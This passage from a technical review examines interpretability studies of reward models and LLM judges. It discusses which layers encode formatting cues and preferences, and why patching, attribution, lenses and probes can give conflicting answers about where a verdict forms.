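A search for components that affect the score might find surface cues in different layers. It could rank each feature by how much removing it changes the score, then check which influential features respond to formatting. Some of these might lie in layers where formatting has already merged with other properties, such as how organised an answer seems. Both studies' methods would tend to miss such a feature. An answer can be well organised without Markdown, so the feature might respond almost equally to both versions of a matched pair and correlate only loosely with the number of asterisks.

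### How much does preference training change the early layers?

The base model could already detect bold markers before preference training. He et al. trained the autoencoders by running ordinary web text through the base model, and the autoencoders contained a feature for these markers. They also reconstruct the first ten layers of the reward model about as well as those of the base model, which suggests that preference training changed these layers little. If so, the reward model came to rely on formatting mainly through changes to later weights, which determine how the early features affect the score.

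Other comparisons also found larger changes in later layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much training on example answers changed the weights of OLMo2-13B, an open language model. The weights changed very little in the early layers, and the changes grew steadily after the midpoint. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that instruction training altered the activations of later layers in Gemma 2 9B, but only when the input was an instruction. That study notes that the developers may have trained only the later layers. Activations can also change more in later layers even if training has changed all layers equally, because each layer passes its changes on to the next. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that even during the original training on text, the earliest layers of the Pythia models changed very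 little after an initial phase.

These results concern language models that write answers. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) looked at preferences directly in such models. It copied activations from the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base version, one layer at a time. This made the base model favour the replies people preferred. The middle layers had the largest effects, and the early layers had little. The evidence is slight, because the experiment used one pair of models and 80 pairs of replies. The study's regression singles out layer 8 of 16, but that layer's coefficient is negative, meaning that larger changes there went with smaller gains.

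Good reconstruction also doesn't rule out important changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that autoencoders can keep working after further training because the same features remain relevant, even though their distribution has shifted. Suppose preference training made the bold-marker feature 30% stronger. An autoencoder could still reconstruct the new activations well by assigning that feature a higher value, but every later layer would receive a stronger signal about bold text. Checking for this would require comparing the feature's strength in the base and reward models on the same texts.

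At least part of the reliance on surface cues must come from the end of the network, because the base model has no reward direction until developers add one and train it on preferences.

The six models Sun and colleagues studied encode formatting in similar layers but differ widely in how much they rely on style. Formatting features cluster in the first four layers of all six, but the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench ranges from 30.2 points for URM to 58.0 for the Tulu model. URM is the most informative case because its developers made it by training the Skywork reward model further. Skywork's gap is 41.6 points, so the extra training reduced the influence of style by about a quarter while the formatting features stayed in the early layers. URM also calculates its score differently, by weighting separate ratings of five attributes after the last layer.

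## In which layers does the preference take shape?

A reward model can register bold text within its first few layers, but it outputs a score only after the last one. To see when one answer starts to pull ahead of another, Nadaf calculates a provisional score after every layer, as if the network ended there. This method, the reward lens, projects the residual stream at the last token onto the reward direction:

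provisional score after layer l = w·h(l) + b,

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, and w and b are the weights and constant that produce the real score. The difference between two answers' provisional scores is the gap at that layer. Nadaf records how far through the network the gap first reaches half its final size in the same direction. If an answer finally wins by 6.4 points, for example, this is the first layer after which it leads by at least 3.2.

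Nadaf used the lens on two 32-layer reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate ratings of an answer into one score. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

| Type of comparison | Pairs | Half-gap depth, Skywork | Half-gap depth, ArmoRM | Average final gap, Skywork | Average final gap, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
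| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 6.4 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 9.4 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 5.2 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, the halfway point comes at about the 29th layer for all four types of comparison. In ArmoRM it comes between about the 21st and the 25th, and it varies much more from pair to pair.

In Skywork, a lead appears slightly later in the verbosity comparisons than in the others. One might expect it to appear early if length settled these comparisons as soon as early layers registered it. But a late lead doesn't rule out an early cause, because an early layer could store an answer's length in a direction that leaves the provisional score unchanged, and the 29th layer could then use it to change the score.

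Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its 19 ratings, but the way depth was measured may also contribute. ArmoRM weights the ratings differently for each prompt, so it has no single reward direction, and Nadaf used the unweighted average of the 19 directions. The gaps along this average are also tiny. When the final gap is close to zero, a small fluctuation in an early layer can reach half of it. This may be why the correctness comparisons, which have the smallest gap, also have the earliest depth.

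### Attribution to the last MLPs

The largest direct contributions to the score come from the end of the network. In Skywork, the last layer's MLP is among the ten components with the largest attributions in at least 198 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. The MLP before it is among them in at least 195. In one helpfulness comparison, the last three MLPs had attributions of 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points.

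ArmoRM's last MLP is nearly as dominant, but its other large contributors are more scattered. The 13th-layer MLP is among the top ten contributors in 139 of 200 safety comparison pairs.

These figures don't independently confirm the half-gap depths. The provisional score after a layer is the sum of everything components have added along the reward direction so far, so large additions at the end automatically move the halfway mark to a later layer.

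Attribution is also biased towards late components, because it leaves out what a component contributes through later layers. This may be partly why Nadaf found that attribution and activation patching identified different components as most important.

The ten components that contribute most in Skywork are almost the same for all four types of comparison. Any two of these lists have an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00 (the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one), compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Nadaf concludes that Skywork uses the same components whatever the comparison is about. This is plausible for a model with a single score, but MLPs with large outputs would appear on every list even if they responded to different things in different answers.

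### Could the preference exist before the lens detects it?

The reward lens assumes that early layers represent a preference along the same direction as the last layer. Suppose layer 10 of a network computes which answer is better and stores the result in the first number of a two-number residual stream. If layer 29 copies the result to the second number and the reward direction is (0, 1), the lens would show no gap until layer 29, although the preference had existed since layer 10. For ordinary language models, researchers have developed a tuned lens that learns to translate each layer's activations into the final layer's terms, but the reward lens has no such translation.

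Differences in scale could also make the lead appear later than it forms. Reward models rescale the final residual stream to a standard size before scoring it, but the lens skips this step at intermediate layers. Activations tend to grow with depth, so early gaps could look small only because early activations are small. However, Nadaf reports that rescaling at every layer made little difference to the depth at which the lead appeared.

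Chat models can represent a preference well before their last layers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model which of two tasks from a pool of 6,000 it would do. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices and trained probes to predict the utilities from the residual stream. In Gemma 3 27B, the predictions for new tasks correlated at about 0.87 with the measured utilities, and the probe generalised best at layer 32 of 62. If the direction that carries this information changes in later layers, a lens that uses only the final direction could miss the preference in earlier ones.

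Some of that information may be about the task's topic rather than the model's preference. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about but not how much the chat model likes it. This probe also predicted the utilities, but less accurately than the probes on the chat models' activations.

Probes that learn a new direction at each layer tend to work best before the end of the network. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after further preference training with six methods. The probes separated the answers most clearly in the early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model and the training method.

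How easily a preference can be read from a model is a poor guide to how well the model behaves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the six methods, trains a language model on pairs of answers without a reward model. It made preferences harder to read from Llama 3.2 3B, but the model's average score on a chat benchmark rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45. Sinha and colleagues did not intervene on the layers they identified, and they describe their results as diagnostic rather than causal.

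A chat model's activations for preferred and rejected answers also become less alike in deeper layers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 100 preferred and 100 rejected answers and averaged each answer's token activations at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They measured the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. Pairs with the same label were more similar than pairs with different labels, and this gap was larger in deeper layers.

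If every vector is scaled to length 1, this difference is approximately

similarity within groups - similarity between groups = ½ × |m₁ - m₂|²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the preferred and rejected answers. Anything that differs on average between the groups can therefore produce it, including length. The answers were random samples rather than matched pairs, so the widening gap doesn't show that later layers represent quality. At layer 30, answers with more similar activations also received more similar scores from a separate reward model, but that could again reflect quality, style or both.

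### An evaluator shared by several tasks

LLM judges have no single reward direction, so tracing their verdicts requires another method. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five chat models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In five separate tasks, the models rated from 1 to 5 how grammatical a sentence was, how well a hypothesis fitted a premise, how similar two sentences were, how positive a Yelp review was, and how helpful and aligned a RewardBench answer was. Only the last task resembles what reward models do.

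For each task, Feldhus and colleagues paired prompts of equal length that deserved opposite ratings, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical sentence. They measured the expected rating, which is each rating multiplied by its probability and added up. A model that gives 4 and 5 a probability of one half each has an expected rating of 4.5. They then estimated how much each connection between two components, called an edge, contributed to the difference between the prompts:

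edge score = (sender's output on prompt 1 - sender's output on prompt 2)·g.

Here g is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the expected rating is to small changes in the receiving component's input. An edge scores highly if the sender responds differently to the two prompts and that difference affects the rating. This method, edge attribution patching, approximates the results of activation patching without a separate run for each edge. That saves a lot of computation, since Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task alone. Although the name includes "attribution", the method estimates an edge's effect on the output, not its contribution along a reward direction.

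To test the selected edges, Feldhus and colleagues ran each model on one prompt, gave the highest-scoring edges their values from the other prompt, and measured how much of the difference in expected rating this recovered. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of it. For Gemma 3 27B on RewardBench, five were enough. Randomly chosen edges recovered almost nothing.

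The method failed for Gemma 3 12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero. It worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks, and that model's recovery on Yelp peaked at about 40%.

Feldhus and colleagues repeated the search with prompts that asked for a label, such as "Yes" or "No", instead of a rating. "Latent Evaluator" is their name for the part of the network that both formats use. Different tasks share much of it, mostly in the middle to late layers. In Gemma 3 12B, about half or more of the components involved in the selected edges are the same for any two tasks.

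The location is less clear than this suggests. The shared part also contains early MLPs that process the input, and the researchers excluded the earliest layers when they calculated the overlap between tasks. The edges identified also depend on the method. A second gradient-based method identified the same middle-to-late region and shared about 42% of its edges with the first. A slower method that tests edges by removing them shared only 2 to 3%, which was more than chance, but the comparison used just ten pairs of prompts.

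### Is the shared part specific to judging?

If the shared evaluator only judges, removing it should leave a model's factual knowledge intact. Feldhus and colleagues set the outputs of its components to zero and tested the models on multiple-choice questions. As a control, they removed equally many randomly chosen components of the same types, three times per model. The results on clinical knowledge (in % correct) were:

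| Model | Components removed | Before | Without evaluator | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 78 | 48 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 76 | 47 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 79 | 18 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 88 | 85 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 79 | 82 | 80.0 |

Gemma 3 12B is the exception, since removing its evaluator did far more damage than removing random components. Three attention heads caused part of this damage. Removing them alone lowered accuracy to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect. Removing these heads didn't affect how well the model completed factual sentences without options to choose from, but removing the whole evaluator did. Removing the whole evaluator also affected this task in Gemma 3 27B, so neither model's evaluator is fully separate from factual recall.

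The other results are weaker evidence of a specialised evaluator than they seem. A random selection can include a component that almost every task needs, and removing the evaluator then looks mild compared with removing that selection. For Qwen2.5-14B, the control results had a standard deviation of 31.2 percentage points across only three random selections, so removing some of them must have been much more damaging than removing others.

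The evidence that judgment itself collapses comes from a different intervention. Feldhus and colleagues replaced the evaluator's edges one after another with values from the opposite prompt, and the ratings broke down. They had selected those edges because such replacements should change the rating. The difference between the effects on judgment and on knowledge is therefore partly due to the different methods used.

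Checking facts also uses many of the same components. The researchers used the 200 highest-scoring edges to trace how the models judge whether a claim is true. The result included 78 to 92% of the evaluator's components in Gemma 3 12B and 49 to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. This overlap is unsurprising, because judging an answer often requires checking its claims, and it suggests that these layers do more than detect style.

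### When the requested format changes the verdict

A judge's verdict can depend on whether the prompt asks for a number or a word. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when Feldhus and colleagues asked whether they were similar. The contradiction is mild because 3 is the middle of the scale. Their explanation is that the shared evaluator forms a stable judgment, which other components, called Task Formatters, turn into a number or a label in the last layers. They attribute the contradiction to this final step.

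Researchers copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that had received a high rating into one that the model would have answered with "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict to the positive label in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. The model never answered "5", the rating it had been about to give in the original prompt, so the copied activations conveyed something more general than that word.

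In the other four models, the same procedure changed only 5 to 41% of verdicts on RewardBench. Feldhus and colleagues believe that these models' formatters don't accept the copied pattern. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might depend on the format, and another of their experiments makes this more likely. A direction derived from grammar ratings worked across tasks, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average rating of hypotheses from 2.75 to 4.94. But a direction derived from yes-or-no judgments of similarity did not noticeably raise similarity ratings in four of the five models, and it raised them by only 0.43 in Llama 3.1 8B. In some models, the shared direction may partly represent "give a high number".

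Judging and formatting aren't cleanly separated by depth either. On the grammar task, Gemma 3 12B has attention heads specific to one format from layer 6 to layer 47, counting from 0. Three heads that serve both formats are in its last three layers. Signals that the next token will be a number appear in its MLPs from layer 25, about halfway through.

Bypassing the formatters also did little to improve the ratings, which suggests that the formatters don't badly distort good judgments. Feldhus and colleagues took a score directly from one direction in the evaluator and compared it with human labels on RewardBench. In four models, this score correlated with the labels more strongly than the model's own rating did, by 0.003 to 0.022. In the fifth, its correlation was 0.068 lower.

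Even so, much of the inconsistency between formats plausibly comes from the late layers. Whether a prompt asks for "4" or "Yes" is as superficial as bold text, but the model has to handle it when producing its answer, so a superficial influence on a verdict doesn't necessarily come from the early layers. Standard reward models don't have this source of inconsistency because they always output a score.

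### What the middle-layer result means

When Chaudhury copied activations from the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B into the base version, the results also pointed to the middle of the network. The experiment's LASSO regression predicts the gain from how far apart the two versions' activations are at each layer. LASSO penalises large coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero, and only layer 8 of 16 kept a nonzero coefficient.

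Singling out one layer may make the effect look more localised than it is. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the distances used in the regression are probably correlated. LASSO often keeps one of several highly correlated predictors and drops the rest. With only 80 pairs of answers, the regression could have selected layer 7 or 9 in another sample.

If Chaudhury copied the full residual stream, as the description suggests, the activations copied at layer 8 also carry the changes that training made in all the earlier layers. The base model's later layers could use those activations, but layer 8 need not have produced the useful information in them. In a further test at layer 9, copying only four main directions of variation gave nearly the full effect, so that information may be fairly simple.

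### Why the studies name different layers

The models do different tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same layer to matter most in all of them. Skywork scores a finished answer, the judges in the study by Feldhus and colleagues produce a number or a label, and Chaudhury measured the probability a chat model assigns to preferred replies.

But even within one model, the answer depends on the method. In Gemma 3 27B, Gilg and colleagues' probe worked best at layer 32, whereas steering with the probe's direction worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. They steered the model's choices by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. At layer 23, this made the model choose the former task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the sign, while a random direction had no effect.

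The discrepancy may arise because the two methods work at different positions in the text. The probe uses a token at the end of the prompt, which receives information about a task through attention. Steering changes the task's own tokens, so it has to happen before attention passes that information on. By layer 32, it may be too late to change the choice by steering the task's tokens, even though the preference is easiest to read at the end of the prompt.

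The definitions also differ. The half-gap depth is the layer where a lead along the final reward direction becomes large, so it will tend to be late. A probe's best layer is the one where the preference is easiest to extract along any direction. Edge scores identify connections that affect the output, which can be spread over many layers.

All these measurements could be correct for the same network. Layer 3 might register asterisks and words, layer 12 might combine them into an estimate of quality, a probe might recover that estimate most accurately at layer 20, and layer 29 might convert it into a score. The reward lens would then point to layer 29 and the probe to layer 20. Neither result would show how much the asterisks contributed to the estimate at layer 12, because the answers in these experiments differ in content as well as style.

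## Do early layers cause the verdict?

The most direct evidence that early layers cause a verdict is a patching experiment by Nadaf on the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. Nadaf took one helpfulness comparison and ran the preferred answer through the network 64 times. Each time, Nadaf replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer with its output on the rejected answer, then measured how much the score changed. The largest effects came from the start of the network, and the largest attributions from the end (counting layers from 0):

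| Largest patching effects | Points | Largest attributions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 0 | 30.31 | MLP, layer 31 | 5.60 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 11.53 | MLP, layer 30 | 1.90 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 6.09 | MLP, layer 29 | 0.91 |

Swapping the late MLPs had almost no effect, and the early sublayers had unremarkable attributions. Taken alone, the patching effects suggest that the first two layers determine the verdict. These layers are among those that encode surface cues most clearly.

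On a correctness comparison, however, attention sublayers in the middle of the same network had the largest effects: 15.75 points in layer 11, 13.94 in layer 9 and 13.03 in layer 14.

Nadaf also ranked all 64 sublayers by the size of their attribution and of their patching effect, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the sublayers in the same order.

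| Comparison | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | -0.445 | -0.282 |
| Correctness | -0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | -0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | -0.256 | -0.027 |

Attribution does not identify the sublayers with the largest patching effects. In Skywork, sublayers with large attributions tended to have small patching effects, and in ArmoRM attribution and patching effect were unrelated on average.

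Each figure comes from a single pair of answers, the first of its type in the data, so the experiment uses only three pairs per model. The correlation for Skywork on helpfulness is statistically significant (p = 0.0002), but that test treats the 64 sublayers of one pair as the sample, so it doesn't show whether another pair would give a similar result. Single sublayers can also have a large influence. For ArmoRM on correctness, the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the effects, is +0.125, while the ordinary correlation, which also uses their sizes, is +0.42. Nadaf therefore treats the individual figures as point estimates. Patching all the sublayers took about 30 minutes per pair on one graphics processor, so 200 pairs would take around 100 hours, which is feasible for most laboratories.

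### How attribution and patching can both be right

A small made-up network shows how the two methods can disagree without either being wrong. An early component, a, carries one fact about the answer, with a value of 1 or 0. Two late components, b and c, read that value and each output 5a. The score is

score = min(5, b + c).

For an answer with a = 1, both late components output 5 and the score is capped at 5. For an answer with a = 0, the score is 0. Starting from the answer with a = 1, swapping in values from the other answer has these effects:

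- Swapping a sets b and c to 0 as well, so the score falls by 5.
- Swapping b alone leaves c at 5, so the score stays at 5.
- Swapping b and c together lowers the score by 5.

Attribution measures what each component adds directly to the score, so it gives 5 points each to b and c and nothing to a. Patching one component at a time measures how much the score depends on that component alone, and it gives all the credit to a and none to b or c.

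In the example above, every number would be the same whether a = 1 meant that the answer is correct or that it contains bold text. Likewise, a large patching effect in an early layer doesn't show which property of the answer produced it.

Real layers carry many facts at once, which makes the problem worse. Suppose layer 0 passes on both the asterisks and the words that later layers need to check a claim. Suppose also that bold text adds 0.1 points to the score and a true claim adds 6. Replacing the layer's output on a bold, true answer with its output on a plain, false one then lowers the score by 6.1. A researcher who knew only that layer 0 encodes bold text might attribute the whole drop to formatting, which accounts for less than 2% of it.

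The result also depends on the direction of the swap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising inserts activations from the worse case into the better one, which tests whether a component is necessary. Denoising does the reverse and tests whether the component is sufficient. In the made-up network, noising b changes nothing, but setting b to 5 in the answer with a = 0 raises the score from 0 to 5, so b is sufficient. Nadaf used noising, which tends to miss components that can stand in for one another. The library also supports denoising, and running both on the same pairs would show how many late components the experiment missed.

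### Swapping the first layer nearly swaps the text

Nadaf swapped each sublayer's output across the text, not only at the last token. Both texts begin with the same prompt, and a token's activations depend only on the tokens up to that point, so swapping activations within the prompt changes nothing. Within the answer, each position receives the sublayer's output for the token at the same position in the other answer. In the leaf example, the position of "chlorophyll" might receive layer 0's output for "autumn".

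If the embeddings and both sublayers of layer 0 were swapped between two answers of equal length, layers 1 to 31 would receive exactly what they receive for the other answer, so they would produce the other answer's score. The score would change by the full gap between the two answers, whether that gap came from a factual error, a rude tone or missing bold text. A swap this early therefore can't show why the scores differ.

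Swapping only the MLP output gives later layers the embedding of one word combined with the MLP output for another. This combination matches neither answer, and probably no text the model has ever processed. The score can then fall outside the range of the two original scores.

The size of the largest effect suggests that this happened. The two answers in Skywork's helpfulness comparisons differ by 6.4 points on average. If this pair had an average gap, a fall of 30.31 points would put the patched answer about 24 points below the rejected one. A transfer of the preference from one answer to the other could explain the whole effect only if the pair's gap were about 30 points, nearly five times the average.

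The attributions make such a gap unlikely. If they are differences between the two answers, the three largest add up to 8.41 points. The remaining 62 terms, none larger than 0.91, would have to add another 22 points, almost all in the same direction. This check is rough because attributions leave out the rescaling before the final score. Still, the most likely explanation is that swapping the first MLP disrupted the computation. Disruption may also explain the middle-layer effects in the correctness comparison, since the largest, 15.75 points, is 3.5 times the average gap for correctness.

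Chaudhury's experiment, in which the early layers had little effect, avoided mismatched words by copying activations between two versions of a model that read the same text. The study also tried copying random activations and the model's own activations, to check that copying alone did not produce the effect. The difference between Chaudhury's and Nadaf's results fits the idea that early layers look important in Nadaf's experiment because its texts differ. Another possible explanation is that instruction training changed the early layers very little, leaving almost nothing to transfer in Chaudhury's experiment.

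### Why the last MLPs seemed not to matter

Nadaf explains the weak effects of late MLPs by redundancy. If one fails, parallel paths compensate, whereas nothing later in the network can replace what the early layers provide. That may be true of some late components, but it can't be true of the MLP in layer 31, because no later component exists to compensate for it. If its attribution of 5.60 points is a difference between the two answers, replacing its output at the last token should have changed the score by a similar amount, allowing for the final rescaling.

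A likelier explanation is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It copies activations only up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred answer was longer, its last token, which determines the score, kept its own activations. Changes at other positions can reach that token only through attention in a later layer, so an MLP swap in layer 31, the final layer, cannot affect the score. A swap in layer 30 can affect it only through the attention sublayer of layer 31, while a swap in layer 0 can act through 31 attention sublayers.

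Under these conditions, patching would produce large early effects and negligible late ones even if the model's last layers computed the whole judgment. The near-zero effect at layer 31 would be expected if the preferred answer was longer. If it was shorter, there would be a different mismatch, because its last token would receive activations from the middle of the rejected answer. Using answers with the same number of tokens would avoid both problems.

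### When later components offset a swap

Redundancy does distort patching results elsewhere in the network, as researchers had documented in ordinary language models before anyone tried patching on reward models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the score of the model's most likely next word. The direct effect, which corresponds to attribution, is how much the layer's own output adds to that score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output from other prompts and every later layer responds to the change.

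For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though a swap removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention sublayer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss. A middle layer can therefore contribute a lot to an output and still look fairly unimportant in a patching experiment.

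The early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect. Nadaf found the same pattern in Skywork, but the model in this study was completing facts, not judging anything. Its early layers had large effects because the name "Honus Wagner" has to pass through them, which is not evidence that the model picks a sport based on punctuation. We would therefore expect a large patching effect and a small attribution in the same early layer of any language model, whether or not it relies on surface cues.

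*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation after swaps of single attention heads, using general training text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied between heads, so researchers can't correct patching results by multiplying every effect by a fixed factor.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most of the components that seem to "repair" a model after another component is removed were active all along, rather than switching on in response. Suppose one component adds 10 points to a score, and a later one subtracts 30% of whatever the first adds. Their net contribution is 7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 7, not 10. The later component seems to have compensated for 3 points, but only because it no longer has a signal to subtract from.

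To tell these two accounts apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a component's signal instead of simply removing it. They had four chat models judge whether statements were true, using pairs that differed only in the asserted fact. If m is the average of a neuron's two activations on a pair and Δ is the difference between them, they set the activation to

a(λ) = m - λΔ/2.

The neuron has its normal value at λ = 1 and its value for the opposite statement at λ = -1, and at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A backup that switches on would respond suddenly at some value of λ, whereas constant opposition would give a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the responses at intermediate values fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

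Ahmad and colleagues also found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict, and that all of these neurons were in layer 18 or later. In Llama 3 8B, it was a single neuron in layer 18 of 32. The experiment used matched pairs and changed only these one or two neurons, so it isolates the cause of a verdict much better than swapping a whole sublayer between unrelated texts. But they tested only components whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Such components are easier to recognise near the end of the network, so the search would probably have missed an important neuron in layer 2.

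### What happens when the first layer is missing

Deleting early layers is another way to find out what they do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) removed the layers of a language model one at a time and measured how well it still predicted text. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other made almost no difference. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B. Removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers tested did little damage. Layer 12 was the least important, while removing layer 0 or 1 was catastrophic.

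Deleting a layer is a cruder intervention than swapping one, but it raises the same problem of interpretation. A model without its first layer can't predict text of any kind, so early layers are necessary for judging in the same way that they are necessary for everything else the model does. If the model also gave poor verdicts, that would be because it could no longer process the answers, and the result wouldn't show how much bold text influences its verdicts.

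*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* found that models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy when researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, and that deeper models were more robust. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) removed layers step by step, starting with those whose loss did the least damage. Performance held up while the removed layers were ones where a decision was already visible. It collapsed abruptly once the cuts reached the early-to-middle layers, where no decision was visible yet. The study describes these earlier layers as scaffolding for the decision.

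These experiments concern text prediction and general tasks, and no comparable test seems to exist for reward models. Deletion and swapping can also give different results, as they did at the output of the first layer's MLP in a small trained network described in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026). Repeating Nadaf's experiment with deletion instead of swaps would therefore not settle whether early layers cause the verdict.

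### A similar mismatch with typos

A study of typing errors gives a closer parallel, because the researchers knew which surface property they had changed. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave five language models school mathematics problems containing typos and similar errors, such as misread letters, odd spacing and words swapped for sound-alikes. When a model solved only the clean version of a problem, they inserted the activations from the clean text into its run on the corrupted text, one layer at a time, and counted how often it recovered the right answer.

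This was most effective in early layers. Recovery peaked in layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and in layer 1 in Llama 3 8B. The method worked best on these two models. Restoring every layer at once recovered 100% of the failed examples in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama 3 8B. But the results cover only 50 pairs of problems for one model and 100 for the other.

The failures became visible in much later layers. Labiosa and colleagues compared how far the errors had shifted each layer's activations on problems the model still solved and on problems it now got wrong. In Phi-3.5, the two groups were almost indistinguishable up to layer 14 for most kinds of error. They began to separate in layers 20 to 27 and differed most in layers 28 to 32. Skywork similarly shows large early patching effects and a lead that appears late, though in a different task.

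Patching probably favours early layers here for a mechanical reason. A model writes out its solution word by word, and at each layer every new word can attend to the problem's text. Inserting the clean activations at layer 1 gives almost all layers a clean version of the problem to draw on, while inserting them at layer 25 leaves the corrupted version in the layers before it. The early peak may therefore reflect how many layers benefit from the repair rather than where the model makes the wrong decision.

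Labiosa and colleagues then tried to repair the models permanently. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, on corrupted problems with correct solutions, and placed them in four or five neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows how much each adapter changed accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, in the three models where the test was informative:

| Layers with the adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
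|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | -1.4 | -0.6 | -2.5 |
| 5–9 | -0.9 | -4.0 | -6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | -5.3 | -7.8 | not tested |
| 15–19 | -3.5 | -3.4 | -2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | -0.1 | -0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers their diagnostics flagged were the worst places for an adapter. The figures support a weaker version of this claim. In Phi-3.5, adapters in the layers where patching worked best lowered accuracy by about one point, and the most harmful adapter was somewhat deeper. In Llama 3 8B, the worst adapter in the table does overlap with the layers flagged by patching. But when the researchers trained a new set of adapters, the one in layers 10 to 14 lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, patching was too unreliable to flag any layers, since even restoring all of them recovered only 67% of the failures.

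In all three models, adapters in the early and middle layers did harm, while those in the last layers were harmless or slightly helpful. The proposed reason is that a change in an early layer disturbs everything after it, including the processing of clean text. The researchers confirmed that adapters in earlier layers changed the activations for clean problems more than those in later layers did.

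If reward models behave the same way, a large patching effect in layer 0 would be a poor reason to try to remove a formatting bias there. But this extrapolates from mathematics problems, and the harm was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where a model writes only a short answer. A reward model writes no text, so it may be harmed even less.

### Experiments that would test the claim

Patching could better test whether surface cues determine verdicts if the paired texts differed in fewer ways. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping activations between two texts identifies only the components that process the difference between them. For example, swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while swapping between a sentence and its Italian translation locates those that process the language. Nadaf's pairs differ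 in wording, content, length and probably formatting, so the swaps don't separate the effects of these differences.

A test on reward models could use two sets of answer pairs, one differing only in format and the other only in content. Each format pair would contain the same answer with and without bold text, and the version without bold would have neutral tokens in place of the asterisks so that every word keeps its position. Each content pair would contain the same answer with one correct word replaced by a wrong one that has the same number of tokens. Swapping all of layer 0 would still have a large effect for both kinds of pair, since both differences enter the network there.

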